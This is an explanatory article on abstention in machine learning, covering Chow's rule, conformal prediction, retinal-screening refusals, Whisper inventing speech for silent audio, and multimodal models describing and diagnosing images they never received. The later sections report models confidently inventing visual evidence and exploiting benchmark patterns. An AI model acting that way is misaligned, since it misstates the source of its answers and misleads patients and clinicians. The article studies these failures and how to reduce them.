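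The rule is named after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. If the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for abstaining, the system should answer when p exceeds 1 − c. The payoffs of +1, −4 and 0 are equivalent to c = 0.2, because abstaining scores 1 point less than a right answer and a mistake scores 5 less. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same value to point out that the system doesn't need an exact probability. It should answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

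In medicine, the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a false alarm loses 1 point and a missed case of disease loses 19, with the other scores unchanged. If q is the probability of disease, answering "healthy" scores 1 − 20q on average, which is positive only when q is below 5 percent. Answering "disease" scores 2q − 1 on average, which is positive only when q is above 50 percent. The system should therefore abstain when q is between 5 and 50 percent.

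### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability of being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that it is impossible in practice to know these probabilities exactly.

The 1,000 drawings from the calibration example show how the rule can go wrong. The recogniser gave all of them a confidence of 0.9 and got 900 right, so under the payoffs of +1, −4 and 0 it answers every time and earns 900 − 400, or 500 points. But 20 of the drawings were single strokes, and it lost 60 points on these because it got only four right. If it had abstained on the strokes, it would have earned 560. The rule can also make a system abstain when it should answer. If a system reports 70 percent confidence on 100 photographs but would get 90 of them right, it abstains on all of them and misses the 50 points it would have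 earned by answering.

*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites experiments by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule did poorly when the probability estimates had significant errors. Fumera's group proposed a separate threshold for each class. That can help if the network is consistently overconfident about one label, but the strokes and the finished drawings in the example could have the same label, and would then share a threshold.

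*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) restates the rule for softmax networks. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, the average penalty on an input is the sum of the entropy of the true probabilities, which is high when the input is ambiguous, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's, which is high when the two differ greatly. The network should abstain when this sum exceeds the penalty for abstaining. It cannot calculate either part directly from its output, because both require the true probabilities.

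### Risk and coverage

A clinic may find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to put a price on each mistake. Selective classification starts from that error rate. Developers run the system on labelled photographs that it didn't train on, sort them by confidence, and look for the lowest threshold that keeps errors among the answered photographs within the limit. The share of photographs answered is the coverage, and the error rate among them is the selective risk. The figures here are invented, for 1,000 photographs:

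| Answer only if confidence is at least | Answered (coverage) | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Points at +1, −4, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 (50%) | 10 | 2.0% | 450 |
| 0.80 | 800 (80%) | 40 | 5.0% | 600 |
| 0.60 | 900 (90%) | 70 | 7.8% | 550 |
| No threshold | 1,000 (100%) | 120 | 12.0% | 400 |

A clinic that can tolerate 5 percent errors would choose the threshold of 0.80 and leave 200 photographs to a specialist. The point total is also highest at that threshold, as Chow's rule predicts for a system whose confidence roughly matches its accuracy.

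Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold gives a risk-coverage curve. If a system abstained at random, its curve would be flat at 12 percent, because it would refuse good and bad photographs alike. Confidence scores affect the curve only through the order in which they rank the photographs. If an overconfident network reported 0.99 where it should report 0.80 but kept the same order, developers could set the threshold at 0.99 and get the same 5 percent risk. So selective classification can work with poorly calibrated confidence, provided the ranking is good and new photographs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

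A system's error rate on the patients it grades means little without knowing how many it refuses. IDx-DR's grade exactly matched the eye specialist's examination for 54.2 percent of the German patients it graded, but for only 34.2 percent of all those examined if refusals and missing photographs count as mismatches. Counting them that way is harsh, since a refused patient can still get a proper examination, but the lower figure is closer to what a clinic gets from the machine alone. Many studies report results only for the patients the system graded. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 31 studies had left ungradable photographs out of their results.

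Average coverage can also hide who gets refused. In the Indian sample, coverage was about 85 percent for people up to 60 and 67 percent for older people. A stricter threshold might lower the error rate for both groups while leaving many more of the older patients without a result.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, lets a system return several labels at once. The system lists the grades of disease that it can't rule out, and the method controls how often the list leaves out the right one. For a target of 90 percent, a basic version works like this:

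1. Set aside 99 labelled photographs that the network didn't train on. These are the calibration data.
2. For each one, subtract the probability that the network gave to the correct grade from 1. A high score means the network did badly.
3. Sort the 99 scores from low to high and take the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, include every grade with a score of at most 0.85, which means every grade with a probability of at least 0.15.

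Suppose there are five grades, from no retinopathy to the most severe. A sharp photograph with probabilities of 0.93, 0.04, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 gets one grade, while a blurred one with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.07 gets four.

If the new photograph comes from the same source as the calibration data, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the correct grade. This guarantee holds however good or bad the network is, but a bad network has to give larger sets to reach 90 percent.

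A vague input should get a large set of labels because many remain plausible. With the invented figures for Quick, Draw!, an ideal observer who sees a plain opening stroke would have to list 283 of the 345 labels to have a 90 percent chance of including the right one. A list that long is no use to the player, but it accurately reflects how little information the stroke carries.

The basic version doesn't always produce large sets for vague inputs. The most likely label for that stroke has a probability of only 5 percent, so with a cutoff of 0.15 the set would be empty. A common alternative adds labels to the set, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a cutoff chosen from the calibration data. With a cutoff of 0.9, the stroke gets its 283 labels. But the set is large only if the network spreads out its probabilities. If it gives "line" 95 percent, the set contains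 just "line", however little information the stroke contains.

The 90 percent is an average over all inputs, so it has the same weakness as calibration. Suppose 900 of 1,000 new photographs are sharp and 100 are blurred. If 846 of the sets for sharp photographs and 54 of the sets for blurred ones contain the correct grade, the total is 900, or 90 percent, but a patient with a blurred photograph has only a 54 percent chance of getting a set that contains the correct grade. Developers can calibrate blurred photographs separately if they have enough labelled ones.

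The average error rate doesn't apply to the short sets either. A clinic might accept a result whenever the set has one grade and send everyone else to a specialist. Suppose 600 photographs get one grade, of which 80 are wrong, and 400 get longer sets, of which 20 leave out the right grade. The overall error rate is 10 percent, as the method guarantees, but 13 percent of the results the clinic accepts are wrong.

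The guarantee lapses when new inputs differ from the calibration data, because the new score is then no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If developers calibrate the system on photographs from a dark room and a clinic uses it in a bright one, the scores will probably be higher. If 30 percent of the new photographs score above the cutoff, only 70 percent of the sets will contain the right grade, and the output won't show the drop. Different cameras could have the same effect, and so could a new operator, given how quickly the German student's refusal rate changed. For an eye disease that isn't on the list of labels, every set is wrong. Recalibrating on recent photographs from the clinic restores the guarantee while conditions stay the same, but someone has to grade those photographs first.

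### Quality checks and confidence thresholds

A system can refuse to grade a photograph before or after it looks for disease. ARDA has a separate gradability model, which checks whether a photograph is good enough for the disease model to use. A confidence threshold applies to the disease model's output and catches different failures.

| Photograph | Separate quality check | Threshold on the classifier's confidence |
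|---|---|---|
| Dark, blurred or clouded by a cataract | Catches it if the check learned from similar cases | Catches it only if confidence falls |
| Sharp, on the border between two grades | Misses it | Catches it if confidence is well calibrated |
| Blurred, but with unmistakable bleeding | May refuse it needlessly | Usually lets it through |
| Sharp, with a disease that has no label | Misses it | Catches it only if confidence falls |

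A confidence threshold can fail to reject a completely black photograph, as in the factory camera example. Among the gradable photographs in the Indian sample, 82.7 percent showed no retinopathy. A network that defaulted to this base rate when given a black photograph would assign "no retinopathy" a probability of 82.7 percent, which passes the 80 percent threshold from Chow's rule. A simple brightness check would reject the photograph.

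A quality check, on the other hand, doesn't take into account what the disease model needs to grade a photograph. A photograph too blurred to show the tiny early signs of disease may still show large areas of bleeding, so it can be good enough to justify a referral but too poor to rule out disease. Brant and colleagues write that the developers of ARDA set the gradability model strictly to protect the disease model's accuracy, and that each institution could in principle choose a different setting. One drawback of the strict setting is that the gradability model rejected at least 351 readable photographs. Nobody knows how many of them the disease model would have graded correctly, so it isn't clear how much accuracy the strict setting gained.

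People don't fully agree on which photographs are gradable. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* cites agreement scores between retinal specialists of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A quality check trained on human labels will therefore refuse some photographs that a nurse or doctor would accept.

Using both methods covers more cases than using either alone, but the system may still grade a sharp photograph of an unlisted disease. Catching that would require an out-of-distribution score. A quality check is most useful while the patient is still at the camera, because the operator can then darken the room, wait for the pupils to widen or take another picture. If the photograph is sharp but the disease is on the border between two grades, another picture would probably look the same, so it is better to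 send the photograph to a specialist.

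## Silence given to a speech recogniser

A speech recogniser can abstain by returning no text, which is also the correct output when nobody speaks in a recording. Whisper, a recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, often produces a fluent sentence for such recordings.

### One token at a time

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained the speech recogniser Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. Whisper cuts a recording into 30-second segments. An encoder network turns each segment into features, and a decoder network writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder gives every possible token a probability based on the features and the tokens already written. It stops when it selects an end marker.

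The earlier words help when the audio is unclear. "The sky" and "this guy" sound alike, but the rest of the sentence usually shows which is right. When the audio contains no speech, the decoder has little else to go on. Suppose it gives these probabilities for a recording of a quiet room:

| Text so far | Most likely next token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | "thank" | 35% |
| "thank" | "you" | 95% |
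| "thank you" | end marker | 60% |

At the first step, "thank" has a probability of 35 percent, the end marker has 30 percent, and other words share the remaining 35 percent. The probability of the complete transcript "thank you" is the product of the probabilities of "thank", "you" and the end marker at successive steps, which is 0.35 × 0.95 × 0.60, or 20 percent. An empty transcript is more likely, at 30 percent, but a program that takes the most likely token at each step still returns "thank you".

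The decoder's first step resembles a classifier using its label prior when given a blank image. With no evidence from the audio, the probabilities reflect how transcripts tend to begin. But the classifier stops after one answer, and if it has many labels, its low confidence is a warning. The decoder uses its first guess to predict the next token, so later words can have high confidence even though that guess was poor.

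The prior is the best possible answer for a blank canvas, but the only correct transcript of a recording of an empty room is an empty one, however often people say "thank you".

Radford and colleagues saw a related problem while developing Whisper. Many training transcripts included speakers' names, which can rarely be worked out from the audio, and early versions of the model inserted plausible names that were almost always wrong. Briefly training the model further on transcripts without speakers' names stopped it from doing this.

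### Invented sentences in interviews

For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings through OpenAI's Whisper service in spring 2023. The recordings came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that can make speech slow and halting. The researchers transcribed each recording twice, looked for extra text that changed between the two runs, and checked the results by hand. They found invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent. The true rate is probably higher, because this method misses inventions that were the same both times.

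One speaker said only to pick the bread and peanut butter. The first transcript added softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added sticks dipped in egg wash. Both additions suit a recipe, as one would expect if the decoder was basing its output on the words it had already written.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38 percent of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Nineteen percent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13 percent invented names, relationships or illnesses, and 8 percent imitated an authority such as a video presenter or gave a website address. In one case, the recogniser turned a remark about a boy taking an umbrella into a story in which he killed several people.

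Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 1.7 percent of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of recordings of other speakers. Pauses and other stretches without a detectable voice made up 41 percent of the aphasia recordings and 15 percent of the others. In the researchers' statistical model, which allowed for age, education and other differences, a larger share of such stretches was associated with invented text. The estimated increase in the odds of invented text is about 28 percent when that share goes from 15 to 41 percent and about 75 percent for ten extra spoken words, so long pauses are only part of the explanation.

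In December 2023, after an update to Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text. A random sample of 250 recordings from the full collection produced one new case. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced no comparable invented text on the 187 recordings, but this comparison favours them because Koenecke and colleagues had chosen recordings on which Whisper failed.

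### Phrases from video subtitles

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, gave Whisper 301,317 clips of machines, animals, other noises and silence, after removing any that their tags linked to voices or music. Whisper wrote words for 40.3 percent of them. Two phrases account for about 35 percent of this text:

| Invented text | Share of all inventions |
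|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.8% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.3% |
| "so" | 3.8% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.6% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.5% |

Barański and colleagues trace such phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data. The subtitle credit is the best evidence, because people hardly ever say one aloud, so Whisper probably learned it from captions that appeared while nobody was saying those words. Radford and colleagues found many poorly aligned transcripts in their data and removed the worst sources, but some bad transcripts probably remained.

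The sound generally did not determine the text, although a few outputs, such as "meow", may describe the sound, as captions sometimes do. When the researchers cut or repeated 200 clips to make them 1, 10, 20 or 30 seconds long, Whisper wrote words for 52 percent of the 1-second versions, 12 percent of the 10-second versions and 62 percent of the 30-second versions. At every length, less than a third of the invented transcripts matched the text for the original clip.

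Silence produces stock phrases more often than noise does. The researchers added either silence or other sounds to speech recordings, then checked the transcripts for repeated text and for phrases from a list of commonly invented ones. Listed phrases appeared in 68 percent of the failures with silence but only 22 percent of those with other sounds, where repetition was more common. This suggests that these phrases may be the decoder's default output when the audio contains no other information.

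### The no-speech probability

Whisper checks for silence using a special no-speech marker, which was the correct output for the segments without speech in its training data. Radford and colleagues found that the probability of this marker alone did not reliably identify silence, so they combined it with the average natural logarithm of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. OpenAI's program treats a segment as silent and discards its text only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and this average is below −1.

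Fluent text can pass the second test even when the model has made it up. For "thank you" in the hypothetical example, the average is (−1.05 − 0.05 − 0.51) / 3, or −0.54, so the program would keep the text even if the no-speech probability were 0.9. Longer stock phrases may have even higher averages, because most of their words are easy to predict from the words before them.

On seven collections of long recordings, this check lowered the average word error rate from 10.6 to 10.2 percent. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken.

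A lower threshold removes more inventions but also more speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, measured both effects for the medium-sized Whisper:

| No-speech threshold | Non-speech clips that received text | Speech recordings discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 42.8% | 0.09% |
| 0.6 | 29.5% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% |
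| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% |

The threshold helped much less with large-v3, a bigger version. With the threshold lowered from 0.6 to 0.5, the model still produced text for 46.0 percent of non-speech clips, down from 47.2 percent. The no-speech probability must have been below 0.5 for most of the non-speech clips that it transcribed as text.

Some users don't have the no-speech check. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) points out that vLLM, a program for running models at scale, has no setting for its threshold.

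### Voice detectors and phrase lists

Voice-activity detection uses a separate model to find the parts of a recording that contain a voice, so that only those parts reach the recogniser. Barański and colleagues tested two of these models on clear speech joined to non-speech sounds. They also tested a filter that deletes repeated text and any phrase on their list.

| Defence | Transcripts with detected inventions | Word error rate |
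|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| Whisper's option to skip long silences | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| WebRTC voice detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero voice detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Phrase and repetition filter | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero and the filter together | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The error rate can exceed 100 percent because extra words count as errors. It measures the filter better than the middle column does. The researchers counted only repetitions and listed phrases as inventions, and the filter deletes all of these, so its zero in that column is guaranteed. The filter misses the most common invention, "thank you", which the researchers left off the list because people say it so often.

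Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found much less benefit from their own phrase list. Across three collections of everyday sounds, it reduced the share of clips that received text from 47.2 to 44.1 percent. Voice-activity detection reduced the share to 5.2 percent without discarding any of the test speech. However, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) report in *Calm-Whisper* that a recent version of the Silero detector correctly classified only 61 percent of clips in one collection of environmental sounds.

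### Training on noise with empty transcripts

Wang and colleagues changed Whisper itself. Before their changes, large-v3 produced some output for 99.97 percent of 8,732 clips of city sounds. Barański and colleagues found a far lower rate, 40.3 percent, partly because Wang and colleagues counted any output at all. Zolkepli's results show how much the counting rule matters. For 42 recordings of room tone, the faint background sound of a quiet room, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9 percent but produced at least a punctuation mark for every one.

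The decoder has 20 attention heads in each layer, which control how it uses the tokens already written. Wang and colleagues switched off the heads one number at a time, across the layers, and found three that contributed most to the invented text. They then trained only these three on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts.

| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Non-speech clips with any output | Word error rate on clear speech |
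|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Three heads switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Three heads retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% |

Retraining the whole decoder almost eliminated invented text but destroyed the model's ability to transcribe speech. The training data contained only empty transcripts, so a decoder that never wrote anything would have been right every time.

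For comparison, the researchers tested a Conformer-CTC recogniser, which labels each short slice of audio without using the words it has already produced. It produced text for only 13.5 percent of the same clips. This supports the view that Whisper's use of earlier words causes much of its invented text, although the two models also differ in other ways.

The encoder may already contain the information needed to avoid these errors. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found signs of upcoming hallucinations in the encoder's features. By adjusting these features, they cut the share of non-speech clips that produced hallucinations in Whisper large-v3 from 86.9 to 27.3 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

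### Quiet and halting speech

Most tests of these defences check for lost speech using audiobook recordings. People who speak faintly, or in short phrases with long pauses, are probably more likely to be cut off than audiobook readers. Even on audiobooks, the losses can be large. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala edited the decoder's features to suppress invented text, which reduced the share of non-speech clips that received text from 47.2 to 0.9 percent for large-v3. But the edited model discarded about 11 percent of the audiobook recordings. When they applied the edit only to segments with a no-speech probability of at least 0.05, 4.1 percent of non-speech clips received text and about 2 percent of audiobook recordings were discarded. They suggest flagging doubtful segments for review instead of deleting them.

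Zolkepli tested speech loss more directly, with synthetic recordings of Whisper's stock phrases. Whisper large-v3-turbo recovered 68 percent of the phrases. A Malaysian version, whose further training included non-speech audio, recovered 41 percent, although it was far better at returning no text for noise. Adding two seconds of room tone before and after each phrase lowered the Malaysian version's recovery rate by six points, to 35 percent, and turbo's by one point. The Malaysian version also returned nothing for 58 percent of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase.

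Zolkepli proposes training on both noise with empty transcripts and recordings in which someone really says "thank you for watching". He trained 33 pairs of models, with each pair differing only in whether the training data included these spoken examples. Including them reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

The best model wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone recordings, down from 26, and recovered 83 percent of the spoken phrases, up from 70 percent for large-v3. It still wrote words for 48 percent of a set of real recordings without speech, chosen because Whisper had failed on them. Its accuracy across 58 languages also fell. It may recover fewer of the extra phrases with real voices, since both the training and test phrases were synthetic.

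Transcripts of people with aphasia can contain invented sentences and omit words the speakers said. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, compared transcripts that six commercial services produced in October 2023. Microsoft's default model stopped transcribing during long pauses, so the researchers had to use another mode. Across the services, the word error rate was about two percentage points higher for every ten-point increase in the percentage of time without a voice. Cutting recordings at every silence could therefore remove some of these speakers' own words along with the invented sentences.

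### Speech models in 2026

Newer recognisers still invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five systems on both 1,000 difficult clips of noise or very faint speech and a set of whispered Chinese recordings. The paper's own system learns to estimate how reliable the audio is, partly by predicting the pitch of the voice, which whispered speech lacks.

| System | Noise clips that received text | Character error rate on whispers |
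|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio with further training | 35.5% | 4.0% |
| Fun-ASR | 29.3% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% | 3.8% |
| Seed-ASR | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| Xu and colleagues' system | 4.5% | 1.3% |

Fun-ASR invented text more often than Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and was also far worse at recognising whispers, while Xu and colleagues' own system invented text least often and recognised whispers best. These results don't closely fit the trade-off they describe between recognising whispers and avoiding invented speech. Their system had an advantage, since its training included recordings of pure noise and whispered speech from the same collection as the test.

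Transcribe, a 2026 recogniser from the company Cohere, has a large encoder and a small decoder that writes tokens. Cohere lists among the model's limitations that it is "eager to transcribe, even non-speech sounds".

General models that accept audio can make the same mistake. In an example from *HalluAudio* (2026), 11 models received a clip without intelligible speech and were asked what the speaker said. Six made up speech. MiMo-Audio, for instance, answered "Thank you for watching!", and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a sentence about a movie. Kimi-Audio replied that it didn't know. Only Step-Audio-2-Mini's answer, that there was white noise, counted as correct, although Pengi's "static" seems just as good. The question wrongly implied that someone was speaking, which may have encouraged the models to make up speech, much as a question about a missing image can lead a model to describe one.

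## Questions about an image that was never supplied

If a photograph fails to upload, the user may ask an AI model about an image it never received. A multimodal model normally converts an image into tokens and processes them along with the words of the question. Without the image, it has only the words to process. It should point out that the image is missing, but many models describe one anyway.

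*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage effect" for cases where a model describes visual input that doesn't exist, without expressing doubt or presenting the description as hypothetical. In an ordinary hallucination, by contrast, a model might add false details to an image it did receive.

Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and handwritten notes. The researchers sent each question with no image and no other instructions. They used GPT-5 to check whether the response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and counted any response that did neither as a mirage. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average across the categories. When the researchers added an instruction to rely on the visual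 evidence, as evaluations often do, the rate rose to between 90 and 100 percent for most models.

The descriptions could be very precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave BYR 3342 as the number on a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. But models often disagreed about the same missing image. GPT-5 said the tissue on a microscope slide was kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was heart muscle. When asked to name a celestial object, one model answered Saturn, another Mars and a third the Moon. Each model apparently gave an answer that its training made likely for that kind of question, much as Whisper writes "thank you" for a silent recording.

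The same models detected the missing image more often in their makers' chat applications than through the programming interfaces that developers use, which suggests that the applications include some protection. But when the researchers simply added "Number of attachments: 1" to the question, the applications produced mirages at rates similar to those of the interfaces.

### Diagnoses from missing scans

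Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose images of a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology sample, without supplying any images. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diseases were more common in total. The model often diagnosed melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

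Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* that images tend to enter training collections because they show something noteworthy. If a model assumes the most likely image for the question when none is supplied, that image will therefore often show a disease. This explanation would fit the results, but it hasn't been tested directly.

The repeated requests used only one model. Each request also stated that an image was attached and asked for a final diagnosis, so the bias towards disease may be weaker in ordinary use. Models also report normal findings for missing images. In Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that didn't exist, which could persuade someone not to seek treatment. But Gemini 2.5 Pro described the small haemorrhages and yellowish deposits of diabetic retinopathy in a missing eye photograph.

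### Benchmark scores without the images

A model can also answer many test questions correctly without the images they refer to. Asadi and colleagues removed the images or videos from six widely used benchmarks and tested four models. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their original accuracy. The share ranged from 60 to 99 percent across benchmarks and was highest on medical questions.

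These shares include lucky guesses, so they make the models look less dependent on the images than they are. A model that answers 75 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly with images would still get about 50 percent right by guessing at random, which is two-thirds of its accuracy with images.

The researchers also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three of the benchmarks. The table compares the resulting accuracy with the models' accuracy on the full benchmarks.

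| Model | Microscopy (MicroVQA): without, with images | Medicine (MedXpertQA-MM): without, with images | University subjects (MMMU-Pro): without, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8%, 61.5% | 43.9%, 65.5% | 47.9%, 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9%, 63.5% | 49.2%, 65.9% | 49.6%, 68.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1%, 68.8% | 37.9%, 77.8% | 44.6%, 81.0% |

By these counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy when the images were removed. On microscopy and medicine, adding the images raised its accuracy by more than it had scored without them, although the study states that accuracy without images was always greater than this gain. The microscopy questions have five options, so guessing would get 20 percent right. Without the images, GPT-5.1 kept 57 percent of its advantage over guessing and Gemini 3 Pro kept 25 percent. The images therefore mattered a good deal, especially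 for Gemini 3 Pro, the more accurate model.

The researchers propose cleaning a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions on these three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 answered 15.4 percent of the remaining microscopy questions correctly, which is worse than guessing and suggests that the wording of those questions often points to a wrong answer. The method also removes questions that models got right by luck. Three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate about 49 percent of the questions.

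The most extreme result came from a model that could not process images. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 chest X-ray questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the X-rays. On unseen test questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Its training gave it an advantage over both, because it had learned how this benchmark's questions and answers go together. The result is strong evidence that a high score on this benchmark doesn't require the ability to interpret X-rays.

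### Telling the model to guess

To find questions that don't need an image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this check misses some of these questions. When they added such an instruction, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

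The researchers infer that the model reasons cautiously from the question when it treats its answer as a guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if an image were present. Some of these patterns may come from test questions that leaked into its training data. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate when the prompt named the benchmark.

A simpler possibility is that the request for a "best guess" or the request for a written reason changed how much effort the model put into its answer. The drop in accuracy shows that the wording matters, but it is weak evidence that the model has two separate ways of working.

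### Whether the model is at fault

A question such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" implies that there is an X-ray, and the medical requests also falsely stated that an image was attached. The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required the model to select exactly one answer, so it could not decline without disobeying. The benchmark results therefore show how well models can answer without images, but are weak evidence of whether they would point out that an image was missing.

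Ahmed and colleagues used black images and images unrelated to the question to measure how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, treated these images as if they supported an answer 45 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time when instructed to answer directly.

However, the wording of the questions doesn't excuse the Phantom-0 result. Most of them are what a user would naturally write after attaching a picture, and the user would write the same words if the upload had failed. The useful response is to correct the user's false belief that the model received a picture.

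Another objection is that answering from the text can be sound inference. Suppose a question describes a 65-year-old smoker who is losing weight and asks which of four diseases the scan shows. If the answer to 70 percent of such questions is lung cancer, a model without the scan should give lung cancer a probability of 70 percent. It can reasonably answer "probably lung cancer, judging by the symptoms". But if it reports a three-centimetre mass in the left lung, it has invented evidence, even if the patient does have cancer.

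Asadi and colleagues accept that a mirage can contain a correct answer. They object that it misstates where the answer came from. A doctor who reads about a mass in the left lung will take the report as confirmation of the symptoms, when the model has only repeated what the symptoms suggested.

### One failure or two

A model may also ignore an image it did receive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of two open-weight models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL. They labelled a response mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and not mirage-like if, without the image, the model expressed uncertainty or stated that it couldn't answer.

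The researchers reworded each question four times and looked for pairs in which only one version led to a mirage-like response. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict which kind of response a version had led to, using the model's activity while it had the image. On radiology questions from the VQA-RAD benchmark, the probes were right 75 percent of the time for Ovis and 72 percent for Qwen. A classifier that used only the text was right about 60 percent of the time.

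Another set of probes compared the activity with and without the image and was right at least 96 percent of the time on the same benchmark. That result is less impressive than it looks because the label depends on whether the two responses are similar, and similar responses would tend to produce similar activity.

The first probes did worse on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA, with accuracies between 57 and 68 percent. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that these benchmarks mix two failures that have different internal causes:

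- With textual bias, the model answers from patterns in the question and doesn't use visual information at all.
- With a spurious image, the question leads the model to represent visual content that isn't there, and the model answers from that.

To support this, they measured how much a question's text raises the probability Ovis assigns to the correct answer, compared with a prompt containing only "What is the answer?" On average, the log probability rose by 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but fell by 0.41 on VQA-RAD. The radiology questions gave the model no useful hints on average, so its mirages on them must have had another source.

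One test counted against the idea. If the two failures were mixed together, training a probe only on questions that seem to need an image should have raised its accuracy, but accuracy stayed at about 58 percent. The researchers call the distinction a hypothesis and have not yet tested whether changing the internal activity changes the behaviour. If they are right, cleaning up the text of training questions would reduce textual bias, but spurious images would remain.

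### How much models differ

Some models decline to answer when an image is missing, but not consistently. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models on 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs, with the photographs removed. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never declined to answer. Gemma-4-31B declined 293 of 300 questions about which objects were closer together and all 300 questions about whether the two photographs were consistent, but only 21 of 700 questions that required counting objects.

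The reason for this difference isn't clear. All the prompts referred to two images and called for a bare answer, such as a single number or letter. Gemma-4 didn't follow this instruction in two of the tasks but nearly always followed it in the third. A model that passes a missing-image test on one kind of question may therefore fail on another.

More recent models also fail often. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on questions about short videos. Its benchmark, ClueProbe, includes 631 questions that can't be answered even from the full video, such as what a person will do next. The table shows how often some of the models refused to answer these questions when the prompt asked only for a brief answer.

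| Model | Refused with the video | Refused without the video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.9% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.4% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 23.4% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 26.5% | 42.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.0% | 23.3% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 5.1% | 0.3% |

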